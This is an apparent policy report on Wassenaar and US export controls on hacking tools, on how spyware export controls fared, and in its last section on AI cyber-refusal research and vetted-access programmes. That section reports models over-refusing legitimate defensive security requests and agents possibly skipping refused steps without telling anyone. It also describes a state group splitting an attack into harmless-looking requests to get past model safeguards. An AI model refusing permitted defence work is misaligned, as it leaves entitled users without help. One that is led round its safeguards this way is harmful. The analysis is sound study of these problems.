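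The 41 members, who had to agree unanimously to any change, met in Vienna from 6 to 8 December 2016 and left the technology entry as it was. Abdollah (2016), in *US fails to renegotiate arms control rule for hacking tools*, reported only one gain, a tighter description of the controlled equipment and software. Representative Jim Langevin, who had pressed for the talks, told Defense Daily that this change was "simply insufficient" to fix the broader flaws.

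The other governments did not publish their reasons, but some are easy to guess. Most had already put the 2013 text into law and had heard few complaints. Governments that shared the narrow reading in the Wassenaar Arrangement's own training slides would also have seen little to fix. The United States was also asking them to remove a whole entry, on behalf of an industry concentrated in the United States, before it had tried the controls itself.

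### Old and new wording

The Obama administration left office a month later. Members of Congress from both parties urged the Trump administration to continue, according to Lawfare, and the second attempt succeeded in December 2017. Together, the two rounds left the definition of intrusion software alone but changed the controls built on it:

| Subject | 2013 text | Revised text | Agreed |
|---|---|---|---|
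| Equipment and software (4.A.5 and 4.D.4) | For the "generation, operation or delivery of, or communication with" intrusion software | For the "generation, command and control, or delivery of" intrusion software | 2016 |
| Software updates (4.D.4) | No exclusion | Excludes software designed only to provide updates, under two conditions | 2017 |
| Technology (4.E.1.a and 4.E.1.c) | No exclusion for security work | Does not apply to vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response | 2017 |

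BIS and Lawfare both date the "command and control" wording to 2017, but the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (February 2017) lists it among the decisions of the 2016 meeting.

Under the new wording, a program no longer needs a licence merely because it communicates with intrusion software. This helps with the central server that manages a company's antivirus programs, which was a doubtful case under the 2013 text. But the server also installs those programs, so anyone who classed antivirus software as intrusion software could still say that the server "delivers" it. The change did not help commercial penetration-testing tools, many of which BIS later confirmed are specially designed to deliver and control intrusion software.

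The exclusion for updates applies if the owner or administrator of the receiving system authorises the update and the updated program is neither intrusion software nor a tool that the entry controls. This settles the earlier argument about browser updaters, at least where the user has agreed to automatic updates. The exclusion also covers an updater for factory equipment that comes with a support contract, but not one that adds new exploits to a commercial testing kit, because the kit itself is a controlled tool.

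The exclusions for security work made the most difference to researchers. The text defines vulnerability disclosure as identifying, reporting or communicating a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it or coordinating the repair, or analysing it with them, in order to resolve it. Cyber incident response means exchanging necessary information about an incident with the people responsible for dealing with it. Both definitions depend on who receives the information and why, not on who sends it, so a self-taught volunteer has the same protection as an employee of a large security company.

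Moussouris called this approach "end-use decontrol" in CyberScoop's *The Wassenaar Arrangement's latest language is making security researchers very happy*, and said arms-control officials dislike it because they think it is too easy to get around. The US team answered with specific technical examples, including WannaCry, the malicious program that spread around the world in May 2017 and locked people's files. Defenders in many countries had to exchange samples and analysis within hours, and Moussouris argued that no licensing system could keep up with events like that.

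By her account, agreeing on definitions was 90 per cent of the work. Delegates could not assume that "technology" meant the same thing everywhere, because some countries count source code or compiled programs as technology and others do not. This kind of problem is hard to see from outside the field, and the drafters of the 2013 text had apparently had little advice from specialists.

The new exclusions apply only to technology, which in most countries means knowledge. The controls on tools had no such exclusion, so each government still had to decide whether to let defenders share them. Some who celebrated the exclusions described them as broader than they were. CyberScoop reported that researchers would no longer need to worry about licences to share their tools, and Moussouris gave the example of defenders exchanging command-and-control software while they shut down a botnet, a network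 of hijacked computers. Bill Wright of the antivirus company Symantec welcomed the changes but said that the definition of intrusion software was still far too broad.

### The US rule and its licence exception

BIS published its new rule in the Federal Register (2021) on 21 October 2021. The rule took effect on 7 March 2022, after BIS postponed it by 45 days to prepare more guidance. An alert from the law firm Wiley, *Commerce Department Issues Long-Awaited Rule on Cybersecurity, Hacking Tools* (2021), describes the rule's aim as limiting exports of hacking tools to China, Russia and other countries that might misuse them.

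The rule applies to "cybersecurity items", BIS's term for the tools that generate, control or deliver intrusion software, the knowledge needed to develop intrusion software, and the large systems for monitoring internet traffic that Wassenaar added in 2013. Exploits themselves remain uncontrolled. Testing tools that contain encryption usually stay under the older encryption rules, which have their own license exception, ENC.

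On paper, a cybersecurity item needs a licence for almost every country. A new licence exception, Authorized Cybersecurity Exports (ACE), then removes that requirement for most recipients:

| Recipient | Does ACE apply? |
|---|---|
| Anyone in the most heavily embargoed countries, such as Iran and North Korea | No |
| A government body of a country on the US lists for national security, weapons proliferation or arms embargoes | No, with narrow allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan |
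| A private recipient in a country on the national-security or arms-embargo list, such as China or Vietnam | Only for vulnerability disclosure or incident response, or if the recipient belongs to a favoured group |
| A private recipient anywhere else | Yes |
| A government body of any other country | Yes |

The favoured groups are banks and other financial firms, insurers, civilian medical institutions, and subsidiaries of American companies. They can receive intrusion-related tools for ordinary security work, but not internet-monitoring systems. The allowances for Cyprus, Israel and Taiwan mainly let their national incident-response teams receive tools to deal with flaws and attacks.

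The final rule, in the Federal Register (2022), defines "government end user" to include government research institutions and anyone acting on a government's behalf, as well as ministries and spy agencies. It also includes utilities, transport companies and arms dealers if a government holds at least 25 per cent of the voting shares or can appoint most of the board. Public higher education is included, so a professor at a state university in Vietnam seems to count. A state hospital does not count, because it belongs to a favoured group and BIS decided that those groups take priority over the government definition.

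An exporter also cannot use ACE if it "knows" or has "reason to know" that somebody will use the item to interfere with information or computer systems without the owner's permission. When several companies asked what would give them reason to know, BIS replied that its general definition of knowledge applied and pointed them to its existing advice on checking customers. In practice, an exporter does not have to prove that a buyer is honest but cannot ignore warning signs.

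The definition of intrusion software has no condition about the owner's permission, but ACE adds one at the point of sale. The company selling a testing tool to a particular customer may have a fairly good idea whether the tool's targets will consent, which an official classifying the tool cannot know in advance.

In May 2022 BIS added the same restriction to ENC for testing tools and code-breaking products. Otherwise an exporter could have avoided the restriction by adding encryption to a hacking tool.

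### The bug report under the new rule

Mulholland's example shows how much changed. In it, a researcher in Poland sends VMware an exploit, along with a full explanation that nobody plans to publish, and a team in India writes the patch.

| Message | Licence needed from March 2022? |
|---|---|
| The exploit file alone | No, as before |
| The explanation, from Poland to VMware in the United States | No, once Polish law includes the 2017 exclusion |
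| The explanation, from the American team to the team in India | No, because that team is responsible for the repair |
| The explanation, from an American employee to a foreign colleague in the same office | No, if the colleague is helping with the repair |
| Questions from the American team back to the researcher in Poland | No, because ACE covers private recipients there |
| The same questions, if the researcher is in China and has no government ties | Probably not, if the exchange counts as vulnerability disclosure |
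| The same questions, if the researcher works for the Chinese government | Possibly, if they contain exploit knowledge and the researcher has no part in the repair |

The 2015 proposal would have delayed the patch by requiring permission for transfers that now need none. BIS's *EAR 'cyber rule' FAQs* (2022) confirms that a researcher may privately send an exploit and its explanation to a foreign manufacturer, even if nobody intends to publish them. Researchers therefore don't have the incentive the proposal would have given them to publish a flaw before anyone had fixed it. For a report sent from Poland, removing the need for permission took the change at Wassenaar as well as the US rule.

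The new rule also lets American companies send testing tools to their own offices in any country that is not under embargo, which solves the problem of the administrator who needs her American employer's tool to check 3,000 devices abroad. A tester can also run the software on a foreign client's network from a server in the United States, which BIS does not treat as an export. Another exception lets testers take the software abroad temporarily on a laptop.

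A manufacturer's questions back to the researcher are harder to fit within the exclusion, which covers information that goes to people responsible for the repair. BIS's examples include software developers, incident-response teams and bug-bounty organisers, but not the person who found the flaw. BIS told exporters that the exclusion does not apply if the recipient has no responsibility for the repair, though one could argue that a manufacturer asking about a report is still "analysing" the flaw as part of disclosure.

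One company warned BIS that staff would have to check researchers' government ties before talking to them, and that this would discourage work with researchers abroad. BIS agreed that exporters would sometimes have to check, but kept the requirement because it feared that people working for restricted governments would otherwise obtain the items. It expected little harm because few exchanges would need a licence. BIS is probably right about the number of licences, but a company may have to ask many researchers about their employers to find the few exchanges that need one. Some researchers use pseudonyms, and some work for a government but look for bugs in their own time.

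The treatment of government recipients is also unclear. BIS warns in its answers that exports to government users in restricted countries need a licence even for vulnerability disclosure, but its 2021 rule applies the exclusion for technology to all types of recipient. These statements are compatible if the warning covers tools and the exclusion covers knowledge. On that reading, an American could explain a flaw to a Vietnamese government team responsible for fixing it, but would need a licence to send the team a controlled tool for testing the repair. Sanctions and the Entity List may still block either transfer.

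General research has less protection than a report about a particular flaw. Two researchers who exchange unpublished exploit techniques out of curiosity are not disclosing a vulnerability to anyone who will fix it. ACE normally covers what a researcher in the United States sends to a colleague in Poland, but sending the same material to a colleague in China may require a licence unless they intend to publish the work. Descriptions of attackers' habits, or of which products have flaws, remain uncontrolled because they do not explain how to develop intrusion software.

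Training raises similar problems. BIS considered the case of an American defender who teaches incident response to a company in a restricted country. ACE covers the company's own security staff. But if a few local officials and their technical consultants also attend, and the session involves controlled tools or knowledge, the trainer needs a licence, so defenders may have to check who will attend as well as what the course covers.

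### Exempting an activity and restricting recipients

The negotiators exempted a defined activity, and BIS then restricted the remaining items mainly according to who receives them and what the exporter knows. The revised rules still contain no technical test that separates a good hacking tool from a bad one.

This works better for defenders because the difference between a criminal and a tester is often not in the software. It also lets a company improve an exploit-writing tool without making it harder to send to a customer in Germany, whereas under the 2015 proposal a better tool was more likely to be refused.

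The arms-control officials' objection is still serious. A spyware company could describe its instructions for breaking into phones as a vulnerability report. But the recipient would have to be responsible for repairing the flaw, and a police force buying spyware is not. The 2017 text also preserves governments' right to check compliance. These conditions make a false claim unlawful but not easy to detect, because private messages leave no customs record.

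Exporters still bear some of the cost. BIS estimated that the rule would produce 170 extra licence applications a year. At 29.6 minutes each and $30 an hour, they would cost $2,520 in total. Google alone had expected thousands of applications under the 2015 proposal, so the rule would be a big improvement even if BIS's estimate were far too low. But BIS did not explain why it assumed that only 0.03 per cent of shipments under the new entries would need a licence, and it counted only the time to submit applications, not legal advice or the work of checking recipients. One commenter called the result a gross underestimate, though nobody offered BIS another figure.

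Lawyers found the ACE exception hard to use. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) argued that ACE depends so heavily on the facts of each case that it helps only a narrow subset of exports. Law360's *Applying Commerce Dept.'s New Cybersecurity Export Rule* (2022) describes a complex series of limits. DLA Piper's conclusion seems too pessimistic, since ACE covers private customers in most countries. But a lone researcher has to understand several country lists and nested exceptions to confirm that coverage. BIS simplified the layout in 2022 after readers complained about double negatives.

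The security industry's response suggests that the worst problems were gone. BIS received 12 comments on the new rule, compared with 264 in 2015. Some people may have lost interest after six years, but companies that had expected to apply for thousands of licences would probably have objected again if they still expected to.

### How long the repair took

The Wassenaar Arrangement's *Summary of Changes* (2013) dates the first text to 4 December 2013. The US exemption took effect on 7 March 2022, eight years and three months later. BIS spent about a year and a half preparing its first proposal. The government took another nine months to decide to renegotiate, then 21 months to get the other members' agreement. BIS took almost four more years to publish a rule based on that agreement, and the rule took effect four and a half months later.

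The need for consensus therefore explains less than a quarter of the delay. The longest part came after the other countries had agreed, when the US government could act alone.

BIS never brought its first proposal into force, so the 2013 controls did not apply to American researchers during those eight years. The uncertainty still affected some of them. Moussouris said that people in the United States had begun to censor themselves. Researchers in countries that had adopted the controls had to rely on narrow official readings until the 2017 changes reached their laws. The delay also hindered the campaign against spyware because, as Korzak points out, the gap between American and European law limited or postponed whatever effect the controls might have had.

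That pace is far too slow for AI models, which companies replace every few months. In June 2026, after the US government restricted two Claude models, Moussouris compared that restriction with the Wassenaar controls in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She predicted that many foreign and openly downloadable models would match the restricted ones within months. If she was right, an exemption negotiated in even the 21 months that Wassenaar took would have reached defenders long after attackers could use equivalent models.

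The definitions of vulnerability disclosure and incident response should stay useful longer than any list of AI models. They do not mention particular tools, so they also apply to a report that an AI model helped to write. A government could include them in an AI rule from the start instead of negotiating them again. They would not settle every case, because someone who asks a model for an exploit may not yet be in contact with anyone who will fix the flaw, and the AI company may not know how the person will use the answer.

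The United States could fix the 2013 controls slowly because it kept them out of force in the meantime. A restriction that takes effect immediately needs an exemption for defenders from the start.

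## Whether export controls reduced spyware sales, 2014 to 2026

Stopping companies such as Hacking Team and FinFisher from selling spyware to repressive governments would have justified at least some of the harm the 2013 controls did to defenders. The best evidence on whether the controls stopped such sales comes from the European Union, where they took effect on 1 January 2015, about seven years before the American version.

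No study can show how much spyware would have been sold without the controls. Sellers and buyers keep their contracts secret, and most known sales became public because somebody leaked documents or found the spyware on a victim's device. The known cases do show how particular companies responded to the rules.

### Hacking Team's licences

Italy restricted Hacking Team's exports before the EU rules took effect. In March 2014 campaigners sent the Italian authorities evidence that Sudan, Saudi Arabia and Egypt were using the company's software. The campaigners asked for a catch-all control, which restricts unlisted items based on their end use. According to Privacy International's *Hacking Team’s Global License Revoked by Italian Export Authorities*, the authorities agreed, and the company had to seek permission for every export. Hacking Team warned its contacts in the government and security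 agencies that this requirement could destroy the company.

Exporting became easier for the company after the EU added spyware to its list. In April 2015 the ministry gave it a global licence, which let it export to many countries without separate approval for each sale. The company still had to report its destinations, which included Egypt. That July a hack exposed more than a million of its emails and revealed its customers, but the company kept its licence.

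Italy revoked Hacking Team's global licence in spring 2016, two years before it was due to expire. *Italy's Hacking Team has license to sell abroad curbed* (2016) cites a newspaper report that the company would need case-by-case approval for 46 countries, and that officials had blamed "the changing political situation" in some of them. Some observers linked the decision to the murder in Cairo of Giulio Regeni, an Italian graduate student, but the real reason is unknown. Hacking Team's spokesman expected the government to approve its sales, and Privacy International warned that little prevented officials from approving them.

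The clearest lost sale was Hacking Team's contract with Sudan, but export controls did not cause the loss. The company cancelled the contract after United Nations investigators monitoring the arms embargo on Darfur began asking questions. It later closed, but a hack had already damaged it badly, so its closure is weak evidence that licensing worked.

### FinFisher and the missing licence

In June 2017 somebody set up a website that imitated the campaign site of a Turkish protest march. It offered an Android app that was really FinSpy, FinFisher's spyware. Two years later four German press-freedom and civil-rights organisations filed a criminal complaint against managers of FinFisher and its sales partner.

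The organisations had to show that the export took place after the licence requirement began. In *Criminal complaint* (2019), Buermeyer, Saage-Maaß and colleagues pointed out that the app's digital signature dated from 10 October 2016 and that one of its components had not existed before September 2016. The German government had also told members of parliament that it had issued no export licences for intrusion software since January 2015. It had issued 13 for telecommunications surveillance and 15 for monitoring centres.

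This made the case much simpler, because the organisations needed evidence of a recent export without a licence. They did not have to prove that FinSpy had harmed a particular person or that FinFisher knew how Turkey would use it. The app alone was not enough, because the EU entries do not control the spyware agent itself. But the organisations noted in their complaint that customers normally could not set up FinSpy's servers without the manufacturer's help. They also relied on a separate German entry for surveillance software.

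Prosecutors had FinFisher's offices searched in October 2020 and charged four managers in May 2023. They said the licence requirement had posed "an existential threat" to the group, according to WorldECR's *Four indicted in Germany for violating export controls on surveillance software* (2023). Within weeks of the requirement's introduction, FinFisher allegedly arranged a €5.04 million contract to supply Turkey's intelligence service with software, hardware, support and training. The contract named a Bulgarian company as the seller and a non-existent customs office in Ankara as the buyer. Prosecutors alleged that managers in Munich controlled the deal throughout and, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Germany Charges Spyware Firm With Violating Dual-Use Export Controls* (2023), never applied for a licence.

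By then FinFisher had already closed. *Illegal Spyware Exports*, an account by Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, one of the organisations behind the complaint, says the company filed for insolvency after prosecutors seized its accounts. That order is uncertain. The insolvency administrator dates the filing to February 2022, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, and prosecutors announced the seizure in March, although they may have frozen the money earlier.

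The investigation probably helped to close FinFisher, but not until seven years after the rule took effect. Meanwhile, current versions of FinSpy kept appearing in Egypt, Myanmar and Turkey, according to *After criminal complaint by civil society organizations* (2023) by ECCHR, another of the complainants. *Predatorgate*, a 2026 article by the European digital-rights network EDRi, says that no executive of FinFisher or Hacking Team has been criminally convicted.

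### What the EU licence figures leave out

EU governments received 320 applications to export cyber-surveillance items in 2024, according to the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026). Only 18 were for intrusion software, while 233 were for telecommunications interception systems and 46 for communication-monitoring software.

| Year | Licences issued | Applications refused | Refusals as a share of decisions |
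|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 330 | 20 | 5.7% |
| 2024 | 293 | 13 | 4.2% |

Officials refused licences for these items somewhat more often than for other dual-use goods, for which they issued 18,549 individual licences and reported 487 refusals in 2024. The figures for these items do not separate refusals by type, so they do not show whether any government refused a spyware sale. They list the 71 countries that applications concerned, but not the agencies that wanted to buy.

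A low refusal rate could mean that officials approve almost everything, or that exporters do not apply when they expect a refusal. The figures also leave out companies that sell without applying. If the German prosecutors are right, FinFisher's Turkish contract would not have appeared in them. Korzak argues that governments need to collect and publish much more data on applications, approvals and refusals before anyone can assess the controls properly.

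The EU's 2021 regulation can also require a licence for surveillance products that are not on its control list if they may be used for repression or serious human-rights violations. This rule resembles the catch-all that Italy used against Hacking Team in 2014. In October 2024, the Commission published guidance on how exporters should check their customers.

### Relocation, resellers and Israel

A licence requirement applies to exports from a particular country, so a company can try to sell from another. *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* (Atlantic Council, 2026) draws on the Council's study of the spyware market from 1992 to 2024, which found that companies systematically set up foreign subsidiaries to get around restrictions. The Israeli company QuaDream used a foreign subsidiary to reach European customers after export controls restricted its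 sales there.

Resellers can also hide the buyer from export officials, because the paperwork may name only the reseller and not the agency that will use the spyware. In Greece, the company Krikel bought Predator, spyware from the Intellexa group, and courts have still not established who ordered the surveillance. Prosecutors can investigate such arrangements, as they did with FinFisher's alleged use of a Bulgarian seller, but in that case the charges came eight years after the contract.

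The largest gap was Israel, which is outside the Wassenaar Arrangement. NSO Group, the Israeli maker of the Pegasus spyware, exports under licences from Israel's defence ministry. Korzak writes that Israel has generally adopted similar controls in its own law, but its rules on intrusion software are less strict than the 2013 Wassenaar text. An Israeli licence shows only that Israel's government approved a sale, because other governments had no vote.

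The Pegasus Project, a joint investigation by news organisations, reported in 2021 that several EU governments had also used NSO's products. EU export controls did not apply to such purchases because the spyware was entering the EU. A European Parliament committee concluded in 2023 that several member states had used Pegasus in breach of EU law.

### Measures against named companies and people

In November 2021 the United States put NSO and Candiru, another Israeli spyware company, on its Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Adds NSO Group and Other Foreign Companies to Entity List* (2021) cites evidence that both had supplied spyware to foreign governments. The listing meant that suppliers needed a licence to provide the companies with American technology, but it did not stop the companies from selling Pegasus and similar products abroad. The listing did not depend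 on the definition of intrusion software.

The listing "significantly dented" NSO's finances, according to Stars and Stripes (2025). It was probably not the only cause, because NSO also faced lawsuits and publicity from the Pegasus Project during those years. In May 2025, Trump administration officials said they would not seek NSO's removal from the list. They also planned to keep a Biden-era executive order that effectively prevents US agencies from buying Pegasus.

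American investors bought NSO later in 2025. According to *Critics pan spyware maker NSO's transparency claims*, critics saw the company's next annual report as part of a campaign to get off the list. The report omitted the number of customers NSO had rejected, suspended or dropped over human-rights abuses, which earlier reports had included.

The United States used more measures against Intellexa. In 2023 the Commerce Department added four companies in Greece, Hungary, Ireland and North Macedonia to its Entity List, as HSToday's *Commerce Department Adds Four Entities to Entity List* reports. In March 2024 the Treasury sanctioned five companies in the group, its founder Tal Dilian, and Sara Hamou, whom it called "a corporate off-shoring specialist". That September it sanctioned five more people and a company in the British Virgin Islands, according to the journalists' network ICIJ.

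These measures work in different ways:

| Measure | What it restricts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| List-based licence | Exports of products that fit a technical description | Companies can move, or sell without applying |
| Entity listing | American technology going to a named company | The company can still sell its own products |
| Financial sanctions | Business with Americans, and assets under US control | Other people or new companies can take over the trade |
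| Visa ban | A person's travel to the United States | It does not stop any sale directly |
| Procurement ban | Purchases by the government that adopts it | Other governments can still buy |

Measures against named companies usually burden defenders less because officials don't have to define hacking tools in words that also cover security testers' tools. They can still affect companies that do defensive work, such as Positive Technologies, a Russian company in the November 2021 listing that also sells defensive security products. The measures also tend to come late, after journalists or researchers have exposed abuse. The Atlantic Council says that a list of names stays fixed while companies change their structure, and recommends also tracking founders, investors, subsidiaries and resellers.

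Governments can also lift sanctions quickly. In December 2025 the Treasury removed Hamou and two other people linked to Intellexa, Merom Harpaz and Andrea Gambazzi, from its sanctions list (The Hacker News, 2025). The Treasury told Reuters journalist Satter that the removals followed a petition for reconsideration and that all three had taken steps "to separate themselves" from Intellexa.

About two months later, a court in Athens convicted Hamou, Dilian and two others over the use of Predator in Greece. The offences included illegally accessing information systems and violating the confidentiality of communications. Each defendant can serve at most eight years, and the court suspended the sentences pending appeal. The two decisions are compatible because the court judged past conduct, while the Treasury said it had considered whether the three had since left the business. But the Treasury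 did not publish the evidence that persuaded it.

### Failure or a legal hook

The controls have a poor record of preventing sales. Hacking Team received a broad licence under them, FinFisher allegedly ignored them for years, and NSO sold from a country that had never joined the arrangement. Governments do require licences and sometimes refuse them, so exports are not "effectively unregulated", which is how EDRi, a group that wants to ban spyware altogether, describes the European market. Some companies may also have given up sales without the public hearing about it.

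The more favourable reading is that the controls gave journalists and prosecutors a legal basis for pursuing spyware sellers, and that later measures against named companies made the controls effective. The FinFisher case fits the first claim well. Selling spyware to Turkey became an offence that investigators could prove from dates and missing paperwork, and the prosecutors' account suggests that the managers took the rule seriously enough to hide what they were doing.

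The second half is weaker, because the US action against NSO and Intellexa used powers that did not depend on the Wassenaar definition, and the Greek convictions were under privacy and computer-crime law. The 2013 debate may have made governments more willing to act against spyware companies, but its influence is hard to separate from that of the scandals.

The FinFisher case also suggests that some of the harm to defenders was unnecessary. The alleged contract was for a working surveillance system with support and training, so the later exemptions for vulnerability disclosure and incident response would not have covered it. Governments could have included those exemptions in 2013 and still brought the same charges.

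## AI refusals and vetted access for security work, 2025 to May 2026

In 2025 OpenAI began adding hacking-specific safeguards to its models. It then met the same difficulty as the Wassenaar drafters, because defenders and attackers ask many of the same questions. In *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (February 2026), OpenAI conceded that such restrictions had "historically created friction for good-faith work".

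### Refusals in a student defence contest

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement of that friction. It analyses 2,390 conversations, each with a single request and answer, from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams defend live systems against professional attackers. All the requests came from people defending systems with permission.

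The models refused 291 of these requests, or 12.2 per cent. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5 per cent, OpenAI's GPT-4o 10.2 per cent, and Meta's Llama 3.3, which anyone can download, 6.6 per cent. The rate also depended on the wording and the task:

| Type of request | Share refused |
|---|---|
| Contains an attack word, such as "exploit" or "payload" | 30.5% |
| Contains no attack word | 11.2% |
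| Mentions authorization, such as being on the defending team | 21.8% |
| Does not mention authorization | 11.6% |
| System hardening (making a computer's settings safer) | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

The models were reacting to more than forbidden words. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict which requests a model would refuse. A classifier that used only whether a request contained attack words or mentioned authorization scored 0.57, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. One that used a numerical representation of the whole request's meaning scored 0.83. The models seem to have learned to refuse requests that resemble harmful ones, and defenders' requests often do.

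The most surprising finding is that models refused more often when a request said the work was authorized. Campbell and colleagues suggest that a justification marks a request as sensitive, or that models have learned to treat such claims as suspicious because attackers make them too. When they rewrote refused requests to leave out the authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 per cent. But they rewrote only refused requests, so the rate could not rise, and some models might have answered the original wording on a second attempt. They also report that models refused half of the requests that combined attack words with authorization, but the published percentages imply that there were only about ten such requests.

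The overall rate is probably too high. The researchers counted refusals by searching the answers for certain phrases, including "potentially malicious", which a helpful answer about malware could easily contain. The figure for malware analysis may therefore be especially inflated. In a check of 200 answers, the phrase search counted 50 per cent as refusals, while human readers counted 35 per cent. If the same ratio held throughout, the true overall rate would be about 8.5 per cent.

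All three models were from 2024, and students in a contest may ask different questions from professionals. Campbell and colleagues do not report whether teams that got more refusals scored worse. A student who is refused can rephrase the question or do the work by hand. The researchers worry more about AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves and might skip a refused step without telling anyone.

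### Judging the request or judging the target

If users' statements about their purpose can't be trusted, a model could be designed to ignore them. Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) propose judging requests only by what they would accomplish in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*. They gave three leading models two requests for the same actions, with different introductions. All three refused one and complied with the other.

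Their framework scores each request on five properties:

- how much of an attack the model would carry out
- how much harm that attack could do
- how much expertise the answer would supply
- how much the answer could improve someone's defences
- how often legitimate users ask for such things

For example, scanning a private program for common flaws contributes little to an attack. Writing exploits for those flaws contributes meaningfully, and writing the exploits, finding vulnerable machines, and running the exploits against them contributes nearly all of the attack. A company can set its policy by combining the scores. The strictest sample policy allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit.

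The scores can distinguish requests that a list of attack techniques would treat alike. Linder and colleagues compare two requests to make a program start automatically, one on Windows and the other on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues put both under the same technique. The framework rates the Windows request as less risky because the task takes less expertise, antivirus software is likely to notice misuse, and administrators do it quite often.

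Experts assigned the scores by hand and sometimes disagreed. The framework also treats each request separately, so an attacker can split an attack into harmless-looking requests. Linder and colleagues cite a Chinese state-sponsored group that did this in late 2025, using a commercially available model to automate most of an operation against about thirty targets. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* recounts the operation from Anthropic's report. As with the Wassenaar entries, better wording can reduce the number of defenders a rule affects, but it cannot show which users are defenders.

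*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (Jones, Dziemian and colleagues, 2026) proposes that agents decide whether to refuse based on the target. Before attacking a website, an agent can examine it to find out what kind of system it is. The agent would always refuse to attack government, healthcare, power-grid and transport systems, always help with obvious practice targets, and decide everything else by context.

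Most security work falls into that last group, for which the framework does not yet offer a rule. The ban on sensitive targets has a more serious drawback, because a technician at a small hospital could never use an agent to test the hospital's own network, even though an attack there could do exceptional harm. Jones and colleagues chose a firm ban because they think an agent cannot reliably verify that somebody has permission.

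The researchers tested eight newer models and found that most judged targets poorly, and that newer models could be both too strict and too permissive. In one test, a simple practice server appeared under the web address of a real organisation in one of the four sensitive fields. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.1 Codex refused every task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 13 per cent. In a more realistic test, the researchers inserted vulnerable pages into real websites from the same fields. Six of the eight models refused at most 5 per cent of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never refused. Models examined the target and then refused, as the framework requires, in only 18 of 800 attempts.

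### Why most blocks can fall on defenders

A safety classifier can be very accurate and still block far more defenders than attackers, because attackers send only a small share of the requests. Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 security requests, 1 per cent of them malicious, and the classifier catches 99 per cent of the malicious requests but wrongly blocks 10 per cent of the rest. It would block 9,900 malicious requests and 99,000 legitimate ones.

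It then blocks 9,900 malicious requests and 99,000 legitimate ones, so about 91 per cent of the blocks fall on legitimate users. In general, this share is *f*(1 − *m*) / [*f*(1 − *m*) + *cm*], where *m* is the malicious share of requests, *c* is the share of malicious requests that the classifier catches, and *f* is the share of legitimate requests that it blocks.

These numbers are invented, but they show which rates matter. The classifier catches 99 per cent of malicious requests in every row:

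| Malicious share of requests | Legitimate requests wrongly blocked | Legitimate users' share of all blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 1% | 50% |
| 1% | 0.1% | 9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 48% |

Defenders benefit only if the company blocks fewer legitimate requests. Catching fewer attackers would not help them. If the classifier in the first row caught only half of the malicious requests, legitimate users' share of blocked requests would rise to 95 per cent.

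A classifier can be worthwhile even when a high share of its blocks are mistaken. In the first example it blocks ten legitimate requests for each malicious one. That may be justified if answering the malicious request could have helped the attacker shut down a power station, but not if the same answer was in a textbook. Attackers can also reword a blocked request and try again. If each new wording had an independent 1 per cent chance of success, a hundred attempts would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, however, and a company can close the account long before the hundredth.

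Fallback to a less capable model reduces the harm from each wrongly blocked request. If the weaker model answers four in five of these requests well enough, only 19,800 legitimate requests go without a useful answer, or two for each malicious request blocked. Anthropic later relied on fallback when it released Claude Fable 5 with a deliberately wide safety margin. The method helps least with the hardest defensive work, which the weaker model may be unable to do. Attackers also receive the weaker model's answers, so the company must be willing to give them that much help.

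### Restricted models and vetted users

The other way to reduce mistakes is to find out who is asking. OpenAI started a pilot, Trusted Access for Cyber, on 5 February 2026. Users who verified their identity would meet fewer obstacles in security work, and selected organisations could ask for more permissive models.

Anthropic went further and withheld a whole model from the public. It announced on 7 April that the model, Claude Mythos Preview, could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. *Project Glasswing* (2026) set out Anthropic's plan to give the model to defenders first. The launch partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million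 in donations to open-source security groups.

A week later OpenAI announced it was expanding its own scheme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work. It could also analyse compiled programs without their source code. At first, only vetted security companies, organisations and researchers could use it. OpenAI also gave it to American and British government institutes for testing, according to its *Accelerating cyber defense ecosystem*.

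OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and wanted to automate access decisions using objective checks such as proof of identity. Anthropic instead chose Glasswing members by how much damage an attack on their software could do. This protects many people through a few organisations, but offers little to a defender whose systems matter only to a small town.

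Anthropic started the Cyber Verification Program for its public models. According to Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, the company blocks activities with almost no defensive use, such as writing ransomware, even for people in the programme. It also blocks exploitation and the development of offensive tools by default, but vetted defenders can have that restriction lifted. As with the US licence exception for cybersecurity items, access depends mainly on who the recipient is.

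### Who qualifies and who is left out

In October 2026 Anthropic replaced the single level of access with three tiers and moved Glasswing members to the highest. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out the rules:

| Tier | Main uses | Who can apply |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations only |
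| Specialized Access | Testing critical systems such as power grids and interbank payments | Organisations only |

A volunteer who finds flaws can join the lowest tier but cannot apply for the tier that covers exploit development. This limits volunteers because a proof of concept is itself an exploit. The lowest tier does cover checking whether a flaw is real, which may be enough for simple cases. The 2017 Wassenaar exemption for vulnerability disclosure does not distinguish between volunteers and organisations.

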